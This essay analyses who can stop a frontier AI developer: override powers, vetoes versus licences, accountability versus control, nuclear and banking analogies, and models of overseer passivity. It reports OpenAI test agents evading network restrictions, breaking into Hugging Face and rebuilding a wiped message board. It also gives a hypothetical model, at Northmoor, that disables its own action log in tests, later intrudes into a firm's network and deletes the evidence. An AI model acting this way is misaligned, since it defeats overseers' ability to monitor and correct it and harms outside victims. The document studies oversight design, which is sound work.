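# Who can stop a frontier AI developer: override powers for boards and regulators, and the separation of accountability from control

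## What is an override power, and when is accountability separated from control?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on how governments might oversee such companies, defines frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The definition uses "could" because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and developers may discover them only after training.

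Executives at frontier AI developers normally decide when to train a model, use it and sell access to it. Much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people outside the company. This raises the question of whether anyone else can overrule the executives, and whether the people held accountable for a decision had any real control over it.

### The decisions at stake

Four decisions matter most, and each came up in public during 2026.

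A developer begins with a training run, in which many computer chips use a huge body of data to adjust a model's internal values (its weights). On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the company's next training run by at least six weeks. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

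The next stage is internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used inside the company first, and some never to be released, because a developer gains so much from automating its own research. A power that applies only to public release would miss the systems that are never released. Anthropic has set itself a rule at this stage too. It waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

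The third decision is release to customers. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The last decision is continued operation, or whether to keep a released model running. Anthropic cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted the controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

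Only the export-control case involved an outsider. In the other three, the companies restrained themselves, and a company that delays its own model can end the delay a week later.

An override power is the authority to reverse, delay or forbid a decision that normally belongs to someone else. An executive who reverses their own decision to launch a model is not using one. Neither is an evaluator, an outsider who tests a model and reports that it looks unsafe but cannot make the developer act on the finding. A reserve power is an override power meant only for exceptional cases. When a reserve power goes unused, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether nothing went wrong or the holder ignored a problem. A stop order is a single binding instruction to halt training, internal use, release or continued operation. It is the most drastic use of an override power; milder uses include sending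 a model back for another week of tests.

### Five features of any override power

Two proposals from October 2026 illustrate how much these powers can differ. The first is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among US lawmakers. The second, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), calls for each laboratory to host an independent team with the authority to halt certain actions. Five questions are enough to describe either proposal.

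- Who holds it? Under the draft bill, a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model at the request of the Commerce Department, and no other official could. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the power to a person who works alongside the laboratory's staff but does not report to its chief executive.
- What does it act on? The bill covers the release or use of a model. The stop in *Who Can Say No?* covers training runs above a stated amount of computing, releases above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents (systems that act by themselves over many steps) operate outside a closed test environment.
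- What triggers it? The bill requires an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Rosenbacke and colleagues set no such figure; they leave the standard of evidence to a later contract between the laboratories and an outside body.
- How long does it last? Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only a separate independent body could extend. The June interruption of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days.
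- Who reviews it? In the bill some review comes first, because the Commerce Department has to persuade a court before anything stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a fast appeal and a published reason for every override, and they would also have someone review the holder's decisions *not* to act.

Whether a holder ever uses the power probably depends most on the trigger. Suppose a tester finds that a model is about to enable a cyberattack that would cost $200 million and injure nobody. Under Anthropic's draft, no one could suspend the model on that ground. The News International noted that reporters thought the thresholds high, and that the companies behind the draft would be subject to it. A lower threshold would interrupt work that was safe. A numerical threshold also still requires judgement. Stock exchanges can halt trading at a preset price level because everyone can see the price,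 but somebody has to estimate whether a model threatens a billion dollars of damage, and that person then holds much of the power.

### Veto and licence

A veto lets someone stop work that would otherwise proceed, whereas a licence requires someone to approve the work before it can proceed. "Veto" is Latin for "I forbid", and Rosenbacke and colleagues trace the idea to the tribunes of the plebs, Roman officials of 494 BC who could stop acts of government without running anything themselves. Medicines are a familiar example of licensing, since a company may sell a new drug only after testing it and winning approval.

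A veto and a licence differ in practice when the overseer does nothing. If the holder of a veto is too busy, badly informed or timid to act, the developer can release the model, but if a licensing office fails to act for the same reasons, the developer cannot. A veto also relies on the overseer to notice a problem, while a licence requires the developer to produce evidence that satisfies the licensor. A licence therefore protects better against an inattentive overseer, but it also lets a slow one delay a harmless model.

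Anderljung and colleagues compared licensing with a supervisory authority that punishes breaches after they happen. A fine leaves the original decision standing, so it is not an override, though the fear of one may change the next decision. An order that bars a product from the market is an override, but it comes after the breach. They considered requiring licences at two points, before wide deployment and before development. Their reasons for requiring one before development were that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that developers use models internally and test them on a small scale well before launch. They thought licensing suits only the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and that a regulator without enough technical expertise risks capture by the industry it oversees.

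Some arrangements fall between a veto and a licence. A developer might have to give notice and then wait a fixed number of days, after which silence counts as consent. This is still a veto, but its holder is guaranteed time to use it. The poll before a rocket launch, another of Rosenbacke and colleagues' examples, is closer to a licence. The flight director asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, as a veto would. Each station is nevertheless a licensor, because the launch waits until every station has said "go".

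### Accountability

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a widely used account from the study of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor has to answer to, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an auditor. This is narrower than ordinary speech, where "accountable" can mean little more than "well behaved". First, the actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it. The forum can then ask questions. Finally, the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

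For Bovens, accountability requires that consequences be possible, but they need not be imposed. Without them, he argues, a company that explains itself is merely supplying information. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine or a dismissal, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum. An ombudsman, for example, may only expose a fault and leave a parliament to act on it. Publishing a safety report therefore does not make a developer accountable in this sense. A particular body must also be able to question the report, and the developer must be able to face consequences as a result.

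In Bovens's account, accountability is mostly retrospective because the actor explains what it has already done, although people who expect awkward questions often adjust what they do beforehand. Bovens lists a veto among the possible consequences, since a forum may block or amend a decision, and in that case accountability includes an override power. But a forum can have every other feature he describes and still become involved only after the matter is over.

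### Control

Control is the practical ability to detect a problem, decide on it and change what happens while that still matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues divide it into technical and institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that someone identifiable has the information, authority, independence and time to order the halt. Each is of little use without the other, because someone must be in a position to order the halt and the system must then stop.

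OpenAI had gaps in both institutional and technical control in the summer of 2026, when agents in its internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. The institutional gap therefore lasted about two months, within a single company that had full access to its own records. The technical gap showed when OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, and the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

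Some decisions also end control. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so any control over publication has to be exercised beforehand.

Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several; orders, laws and financial incentives also direct conduct, but without requiring anyone to explain it. The political scientist Arthur Lupia, whom Bovens quotes, calls an agent accountable if its principal can control it, which means nobody could hold a company to account without also controlling it. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead include accountability in their definition of control, so a person who can stop a system but would never answer for failing to do so does not fully control it. Each definition may suit its own purpose, but each excludes a situation that occurs in practice. It is more useful to define accountability and control separately and then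 identify who has each.

### One release, five parties

Northmoor, an imaginary developer, has trained a new model. Its research team runs 500 tests, and in four of them the model switches off the log that records its own actions. The head of testing suspects a fault in the test setup, classes the finding as minor and gives it one line in an annex. The chief executive reads a two-page summary without the annex. She knows a rival will launch within a fortnight and approves release for Thursday. The board has the right to forbid a release, but its next meeting is five weeks away. A regulator receives the safety report on the day of release. It can demand documents and impose fines, but it cannot block a release. The investors learn of the launch from the press. Two months later, while working for a customer, the model breaks into another firm's network and deletes the evidence.

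| Party | What it knew before release | What it could do before release | Whom it answers to afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | All four failed tests | Call the finding serious, which would have delayed the launch | A manager, if anyone asks |
| Chief executive | A two-page summary | Approve or wait | The board |
| Board | Nothing | Forbid the release, had it known | Shareholders and courts |
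| Regulator | Nothing | Nothing binding | The legislature |
| Investors | Nothing | Nothing in time | Their own clients, loosely |

The chief executive made the decision and will have to explain it, so her accountability and control roughly coincide. The board and the regulator have accountability without control. Shareholders will ask the directors why they allowed the launch, and legislators will ask the regulator much the same thing, but neither body was in a position to prevent it. The board had formal authority (the legal right to decide) but not real authority (effective influence over the decision). More legal power would not have helped it, but receiving the annex ten days earlier might have. The regulator had no legal power to stop the launch, so seeing the annex earlier would not have been enough.

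The head of testing is in the opposite position. His one-line judgement determined what everyone above him would know, yet no forum is likely to question him about it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to find out who did what. A forum can respond by treating the company as a single actor, holding the person at the top responsible for everything, blaming every member equally, or judging each person on their own contribution. Bovens finds the last option the fairest, but at Northmoor it would require a record of how a finding came to be classed as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for such a record, covering choices made before the release, such as which incidents the company classed as minor.

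Suppose the legislature now gives the regulator power to forbid a release. The regulator gains control, and the question of accountability moves to the regulator. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an opinion piece from a libertarian think tank, argues that the US executive already has such power with too little accountability. It complains that the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company in 2026 with "little to no justification", apparently the episode that interrupted Anthropic's models in June. More generally, it contends that officials can impose heavy sanctions without a specific statute, thresholds set in advance or published reasons. Congress and the courts remain forums that could question the officials, but they have much less to question them about if officials need not give reasons.

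## Should the people who control the laboratory also answer for it?

At Northmoor, the chief executive approved the release and had to explain the damage afterwards. Some people would leave that decision with her but make the consequences more severe, so that she takes more care next time. Others would take the final decision away from her, because a person with so much to gain from a launch should not decide alone whether it is safe. This second approach, separation, moves part of the control over a laboratory to a board, a regulator or another body that does not run it. That body then has to answer for what it allows, often relying on information from the company.

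### Why executives should not have the last word

Judges have long held that nobody should judge their own case. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point with football, where the referee is not one of the players. But the rule is too broad to apply to all companies. Bakers decide whether their own bread is fit to eat, and few people object, because a customer who gets bad bread can go to another baker. The case for the rule is stronger when the victims never dealt with the company, like the firm whose network Northmoor's model broke into.

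A short calculation shows how much of the harm a company can leave out. Suppose that an early launch is worth G to the company, that it causes harm H with probability p, and that the company can lose at most L before it goes bankrupt. If the company cares only about its own money, it launches when

G > p × min(H, L).

Say that Northmoor gains $300 million by launching before its rival, with a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But Northmoor is worth only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million, and it launches. A larger fine would not deter it, because it could not pay more than it is worth.

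The company also leaves out any benefit, B, that customers gain beyond what they pay. A decision-maker who counted everybody would launch when G + B is greater than p × H. This treats G as a gain to society, which is generous if it comes out of a rival's sales. If B is $900 million, the total benefit is $1.2 billion and Northmoor should launch. If B is $200 million, the total is $500 million and it should not. Northmoor would launch either way, while an overseer whom the public blames for accidents but never thanks for useful products would forbid both launches. Moving the decision to that overseer replaces one bias with another unless the overseer also has to answer for the good launches it blocks.

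Executives would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they have a personal reason to avoid one. This does not seem to be enough to make people stop developing AI. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, but he still leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

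Competition helps explain why people with such views keep building. Suppose two developers must each choose whether to spend three more months on testing. If both do, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both rush, each gets 3. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and its rival gets 1. Rushing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does (8 instead of 6, or 3 instead of 1), so both rush and get 3. Each would get 6 if an outsider could force both to wait.

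A company in this position may want someone to bind it in advance. The heads of the largest laboratories said something close to this in September 2026, when they called the pace too fast and said none of them could slow down alone. A company's promise to itself is a poor substitute, because the company faces considerable pressure to withdraw it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in eleven months.

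If an outsider can bind only one developer, that developer gets the payoff of 1. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want contractual stops on training and release to take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed. The same problem arises between countries, because an American overseer cannot make a Chinese developer wait. The argument from competition also supports a narrower power than it first appears to, because an enforcer can check that both companies spent three months on testing without judging whether either model is safe.

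Principal-agent theory, a branch of economics, adds a reason that would hold even without competition. It deals with cases where one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and wants something slightly different. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a chain of such relationships in AI, in which society relies on governments, governments on laboratories, and boards on executives. At each link, the agent may know more and have more reason to proceed. The agent can also choose what the principal sees, which leaves the principal worse off than if it were simply uninformed.

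In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) described such a case at OpenAI. A Preparedness Team studied models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a concern on to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and no written rule protected them from removal. The directors therefore had to check the chief executive using information from people he had chosen. Caputo proposed that the board confirm the appointments, that members be protected from dismissal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth.

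Those changes would protect the flow of information without moving the release decision. Principal-agent theory supports such checks more clearly than it supports giving the decision to a supervisor. A supervisor who took over the decision would become another agent who depends on the laboratory for access and expertise, and the public could hardly judge the supervisor's work.

### What separation costs

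The researchers who ran Northmoor's 500 tests know things that no report contains, such as which results surprised them. An overseer working from documents may forbid a safe model, or approve a dangerous one because the warning came in a form it did not recognise. Even OpenAI's engineers took two months to understand what their agents had been doing. Caputo accepts that independent safety teams inside a laboratory would slow its decisions and divert resources from useful products.

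How much expertise is lost depends on which power the overseer holds. If the overseer has a veto, the staff still design, test and repair the model, and the overseer needs to know only enough to decide whether to refuse it. An overseer who chose the training data or set the launch date would need to know nearly everything the staff know. The loss of expertise is therefore a strong objection to letting outsiders manage a laboratory but a weaker one to letting them stop it.

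Accountability should also be fair to the overseer. Under the controllability principle in management accounting, managers should be judged only on results they can influence. A factory manager answers for wasted material and overtime, but not for a jump in the world price of steel. The manager would learn nothing from being penalized for the price of steel, and the job would be harder to fill. By this standard, the legislature should not blame Northmoor's regulator, which saw nothing before the release and could not have blocked it anyway. Legislators can either expect less of the regulator or give it the documents and power that its responsibility requires.

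Applied strictly, the principle excludes useful evidence. Rick Antle and Joel Demski argued in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* (1988) that a result outside a manager's control can still reveal how well the manager worked. A British regulator has no influence over its foreign counterparts, but if three of them found a fault in a model it had passed, Parliament would learn something about the British regulator's inspections.

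The principle also rewards people for not finding out about problems. Northmoor's directors could have asked to see every failed test before each release, but they didn't, so they had no influence over a problem they had never heard of. It would be fairer to judge people by what someone in their position could have found out and done with reasonable effort.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and blame whoever was nearest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". She argues that, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system may take the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three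 Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. They also include Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and abruptly left the pilots to fly by hand.

A laboratory could create the same position by accident. Suppose that Northmoor gives a safety officer a button that stops any AI agent, but also sends her 4,000 alerts a day, which leaves about seven seconds to consider each one. She formally has an override power, but in practice her role is to take the blame when she misses something. A regulator is in much the same position if it has the legal power to stop a model but has only six staff and receives the safety report on the morning of the launch. Its existence may reassure the public more than it should.

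### When approval becomes an excuse

Now suppose the legislature requires Northmoor to get a licence for each release. The regulator checks whether the model can help to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack on its own, finds the results acceptable and grants the licence. Nobody asks about deleted logs. After the break-in, the company points to its licence, and the regulator replies that the company never mentioned the four failed tests. Both are telling the truth, and the victim faces two organisations that can each plausibly blame the other.

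A licence that shields the company from blame can do damage before anything goes wrong. It gives staff a reason to work towards the regulator's tests and to stop looking for problems once the model passes them. Investors and customers may become less watchful too. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a similar effect if laboratories merely publish answers about who can stop their systems, because markets would take this as a sign that someone had dealt with the problem.

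These competing excuses are an example of the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Like Bovens, Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, because blaming everyone treats the official who pushed for a decision the same as the one who objected. His two tests were whether the person's actions or omissions contributed to the result, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

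On this view, one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. The regulator was careless in granting the licence, but Northmoor is no less responsible for its own carelessness in burying the failed tests. Thompson also rejected "someone else would have done it anyway" as a full excuse for an official. Developers make a similar claim when they point to their rivals. As the two-company example shows, they have good reason to want a common rule, but each is still responsible for choosing to rush.

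### Keeping the operator responsible

The arguments for separation support letting someone other than the executives refuse a launch, but they don't justify reducing the executives' accountability. Nuclear safety standards give an outside body the power to refuse while keeping the operator fully responsible, and this middle position addresses much of the dispute.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its *Fundamental Safety Principles* in 2006 as a basis for national rules on nuclear power and other uses of radiation. The first principle places the prime responsibility for safety on the person or organisation responsible for the plant or activity. The licence holder keeps this responsibility throughout the life of the plant and cannot delegate it. Designers, builders and contractors have their own duties, but these do not reduce the licence holder's. According to a footnote,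 an operator without a licence is also responsible.

The same document calls for a regulator that is independent of the licensee and has enough legal authority, money and technical skill to do its work. Nobody may build or start up a plant until the operator has satisfied the regulator that the safety measures are adequate, and the operator must satisfy it again at later reassessments to continue. The regulator's approval does not transfer the operator's responsibility. Similarly, under a companion guide, *SSG-12 Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, an operator whose licence the regulator has withdrawn may no longer run the plant but normally remains responsible for its safety.

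This weakens the excuse that the regulator approved, but it does not identify who inside the company is accountable. The IAEA assigns the main duty to a "person or organization", which in practice usually means a company, and calls for accountability "at all levels" without listing the posts. A later revision of the agency's management rules put more weight on leaders. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights senior management's role in maintaining safety* quotes the agency's deputy director general, Juan Carlos Lentijo, as saying that chief executives and control-room staff share the duty to put safety first. This is a sensible correction after Three Mile Island, although a duty that everyone shares can still be hard to enforce against any one person.

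Applying the principle to AI also requires deciding who the operator is. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, not to individual models. They reason that modern systems combine several models with other software, and that some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system, do not belong to any one model. This approach suits training and internal deployment, where the developer runs everything itself, but the operator is harder to identify after release. Northmoor's model broke into the other firm's network while working for a customer, who had chosen the task and perhaps switched off some safeguards. Unlike a nuclear plant, which has one licensee on one site, a released model may have thousands of customers running it at once.

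### Naming the person

British banking regulators address the question that the IAEA leaves open. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect in 2016 and assigns a bank's main responsibilities to individuals. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, administers the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave.

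The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2018) explains how banks should assign the posts. A bank must put forward people, not companies, and must have different people as chief executive, finance chief and chair of the board. Other designated posts include the heads of risk and internal audit. Each holder has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together. The chair and the heads of board committees have fewer duties than the executives, and these duties come from their work on the board, not from running the bank.

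The most senior person in charge of an area is responsible for it. If the head of share trading reports to the head of wholesale banking, only the head of wholesale banking can hold the post for that division. If two people run a division jointly, each is responsible for all of it, though the PRA may consider how they divided the work in practice. These rules limit the problem of many hands because a bank cannot divide a job so finely that nobody is responsible for it.

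Under *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a senior manager commits misconduct if the bank broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and the manager failed to take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or end the breach. Being named on a statement as responsible is therefore not enough to make a manager guilty. An earlier wording made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but failing to take them is now part of the definition of misconduct. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the regulator also considers how long the manager had held the post. The test is close to the controllability principle, but managers cannot escape blame by choosing not to find out about problems.

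At Northmoor, the head of testing would probably have no statement of his own, since he reports to someone more senior. An investigator would start with that senior manager and ask whether she had required staff to tell the chief executive about any tampering with logs. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015), a law firm's commentary, predicted before the regime began that written responsibilities would make it hard for managers to say a problem was not theirs, and that cases would instead depend on whether they had done enough.

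The evidence that the regime works is moderate. The PRA says it is widely regarded as having made firms safer, but the PRA is describing its own rules. The FCA concedes in its *Enforcement Guide* that individuals fight cases harder than companies do, and that cases against individuals take longer and are more difficult to prove. It still considers them worth bringing as a deterrent.

The government now wants to halve the burden of the regime, an aim the regulators share. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities, leaving the regulators to write their own, and to let banks fill some senior posts without prior approval. Some respondents to the consultation warned that having too few designated posts could leave gaps or overload the remaining managers. AI developers might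 face both problems, because they have fewer staff than a large bank and their jobs change every few months.

Personal liability also has limits, however the law is drafted. A regulator can end a banker's career, but no penalty on one person comes near $50 billion of harm, and the penalty comes after the harm is done. Fear of punishment can also make people choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on the sickest patients. They would judge the quality of the decision instead of its outcome, by asking whether the manager disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. An executive who released a well-tested model that later caused harm would then have a defence, but one who had ignored a warning would not.

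The table compares the usual positions of five parties at a frontier developer in 2026, without a senior managers' regime or an outside supervisor who can stop a model. The party with the most information and decision-making power also has the most to gain from a launch. Arrangements differ between companies and countries, especially for the regulator.

| Party | Can see | Can decide | Can gain | Can lose | Can face punishment for |
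|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Nearly everything, though often in summary | Training, internal use, release and shutdown | Pay, shares and a lead over rivals | Job, reputation and the value of the shares | Breaking the law, or misleading the board or investors |
| Board | What executives and their staff report | Whether to replace the chief executive or forbid a release | Fees, reputation and sometimes shares | Seats and reputation | Neglecting legal duties as directors |
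| Investor | Public statements and whatever the company discloses privately | Whether to invest, sell or vote against the board | A share of any rise in value | Usually no more than the investment | Usually nothing, though a pension trustee may face a claim for ignoring a known risk |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand and its staff can understand | Whatever the law allows, from a question to a ban | Little from a successful launch | Reputation, budget and political support | Acting unlawfully; for a missed danger, mostly public criticism |
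| Outside evaluator | The models and records that the developer opens to it | What to test and report, but not whether to release | Fees or grants, access and reputation | Access, future work and credibility | Breaking its contract or revealing secrets |

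## Why does a body with the power to say no often not use it?

Northmoor's directors had the right to forbid the release, but they heard about the four failed tests only after the damage. Suppose the company corrects this. The board now meets before every launch, receives the full test results and has written confirmation from its lawyers that it can refuse. Over the next three years the chief executive brings it 40 releases, and it approves them all.

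The directors may have judged well 40 times. Or they may have been passive, meaning that they failed to use an override power when its own purpose called for it. Passivity doesn't require laziness or corruption. A sensible overseer may approve a dangerous release because it knows less than the people proposing it, because mistakes cost it something different from what they cost the public, or because it expects somebody else to step in. A simple model of each case gives an idea of how strong the effect can be and when it disappears. (The letters in these models have nothing to do with those in earlier calculations.)

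### An overseer who knows too little

People with the right to decide often just sign what a subordinate proposes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models why. The person with the right to decide has formal authority, but the subordinate has real authority when the subordinate knows much more, as at Northmoor.

The model has a principal and an agent, such as a board and its managers, called the overseer and the expert here. They have several possible plans for a new AI system, such as releasing it on Thursday, releasing it to ten customers or keeping it in-house. At the start, neither party can tell the plans apart, but each knows that at least one would be very bad for it. Doing nothing is worth zero to both.

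The overseer's favourite plan is worth B to the overseer, and the expert's is worth b to the expert. If the expert's favourite goes ahead, the overseer gets αB on average, where α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures how well the expert's choice suits the overseer. If the overseer's favourite goes ahead, the expert gets βb on average.

Both parties then study the plans. The overseer learns everything about them with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The disutility of its effort is gP(E), which rises faster and faster as E increases. The expert learns everything with probability e, and the disutility of its effort is gA(e).

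An overseer who has learned the facts picks its own favourite. One who hasn't could pick a plan blindly, but it might hit on the very bad one. It could do nothing and get zero. Or it could accept the proposal of an expert who has learned the facts and get αB on average, which is more than zero, so it signs. The payoffs are therefore:

- Overseer: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E)
- Expert: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e)

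Each party keeps studying until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. Writing g′ for the cost of a small extra amount of effort, this gives two first-order conditions:

- Overseer: (1 − αe)B = gP′(E)
- Expert: (1 − E)b = gA′(e)

The overseer studies less if the expert is well informed and has similar goals, and the expert studies less if the overseer is likely to overrule the result.

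For example, suppose B and b are both 100, and α and β are both 0.5. Let the disutility of effort be quadratic, so that gA(e) = 50e² and gP(E) = ½cE², where a higher c means that the overseer finds learning harder. The expert's condition becomes 100(1 − E) = 100e, or e = 1 − E. Substituting this into the overseer's condition gives 50 + 50E = cE, or E = 50/(c − 50). The table compares an overseer who finds learning hard with one who finds it easy.

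| | Costly learning (c = 300) | Cheap learning (c = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the overseer learns the facts (E) | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that the expert learns the facts (e) | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the overseer signs the expert's plan | 64% | 25% |
| Chance that neither knows enough to act | 16% | 25% |
| Average value of the decision to the overseer | 52 | 62.5 |
| Cost of the overseer's effort | 6 | 18.75 |
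| Overseer's payoff | 46 | 43.75 |

The overseer who finds learning hard has full formal authority, but the expert has real authority about two-thirds of the time. Easier learning improves the average decision, but the expert cuts its effort from 80% to 50%, because half of its work would now go to an overseer who has already chosen a plan. After subtracting its own effort, the overseer is slightly worse off than before. If the expert had kept working at 80%, the overseer would have chosen an E of 40% and ended up with 52.

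Other numbers can reverse the comparison in the bottom row, and Aghion and Tirole call the net effect on the overseer ambiguous. In their model, though, more interference by the overseer always means less effort by the expert. Northmoor's staff might stop looking for safer ways to release a model if they expected the board to impose its own plan. A board that understood this might choose to look less closely. Aghion and Tirole even find that a company makes the most profit when its managers have slightly more people under them than they can supervise. An overloaded manager is unable to look closely at everyone's work, whereas nobody would believe a mere promise not to look. This finding doesn't account for harm to outsiders.

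Adding even one laboratory can overload a regulator. Suppose the overseer that learns easily takes on a second, identical laboratory, and the burden of its effort depends on the total across both. Its chance of understanding either laboratory's plans falls from 50% to 20%, leaving it no better informed than the overseer that learns with difficulty. With four laboratories, the chance is 9%.

Overseers also sign more often when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole show that an overseer investigates less when a product will soon be obsolete. Their examples are company directors and thesis examiners, who can usually do little except agree if they first get involved when the documents arrive. An expert may have a reason to submit a plan late if the overseer would dislike it, although an overseer who realised this would examine late plans more carefully.

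The expert could also make the overseer's study easier by handing over background information, but it would gain from doing so only if β were greater than e. In the example where learning is hard, β is 0.5 and e is 0.8, so the expert does better by keeping quiet and having an uninformed overseer sign.

All this applies when nobody knows in advance which plan is wrong. Aghion and Tirole note that when everybody knows what is wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, closer checking simply makes people behave better. Looking for buried test results is oversight of this kind, so Northmoor's board need not avoid it for fear of discouraging the staff.

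Signing in ignorance also makes sense only if the expert's favourite plan is better for the overseer, on average, than doing nothing. This may be false for a frontier model. Suppose a release has a 95% chance of benefiting the public by 60 and a 5% chance of harming it by 2,000. Its average value is 57 − 100 = −43, so an overseer acting for the public should refuse even if it knows nothing else. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar case, in which the ignorant overseer can refuse to sign until the expert rules out the harmful plan with evidence the overseer can verify. A licence works this way. If an overseer could demand such evidence but signs without it, ignorance alone does not explain why.

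### Penalties that differ from the public's losses

Test results rarely prove that a model is dangerous. More often they suggest some probability of danger, p, and the overseer has to decide whether p is high enough to justify a stop. Let L be the public's loss if the overseer lets a dangerous model through, and C its loss if the overseer stops a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the model through then has an expected cost of pL, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Stopping is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

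p > C/(C + L).

If L is 100 and C is 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 5%. The public would want a stop even when the model is probably harmless, because a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless stop.

The official who decides doesn't bear these losses. Suppose she loses 6 if she misses a danger, in reputation and perhaps her job, and 4 if she stops a model needlessly, in complaints, lawsuits and hostile questions from politicians. She will then stop a model only if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. If that probability is 20%, the public loses 20 on average when she approves the model and 4 when she stops it. But she expects to lose 1.2 herself if she approves it and 3.2 if she stops it, so she approves. She will be passive in this way whenever the probability is between 5% and 40%.

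Her threshold depends only on the ratio of her two penalties, so it would still be 40% if the legislature doubled both. The ratio is low partly because the most an official can lose is her career, however bad the disaster. A disaster may also come years later, when she has left and several other people share the blame, whereas a company whose launch she has stopped will complain immediately.

She can also be penalized for a correct stop, because it prevents the disaster that would have proved her right. If half of her correct stops look needless to everyone else, she receives the penalty of 4 for those as well, and her threshold rises to 50%. If all of them look needless, it rises to 67%.

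Penalties can also make the official too cautious. This happens when the ratio of the penalty for a missed danger to the penalty for a needless stop is much higher than the ratio of the public's own losses from the two mistakes. Swapping the 6 and the 4 wouldn't be enough, because it would raise her threshold to 60% and make her even more passive. With penalties of 99 and 1, her threshold is 1%. She would then stop a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous, even though the public's average loss is 4.85 if she stops it and only 3 if she lets it through. Users who never got the model might not know what they had missed, so few people would complain.

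Two honest overseers applying the formula may disagree by a factor of ten about p, the probability of a disaster. L, the size of the loss, is just as uncertain. If the worst outcome is the death of everyone, almost any value of p justifies a stop, so the decision depends mainly on whether the overseer believes the story about how the disaster could happen.

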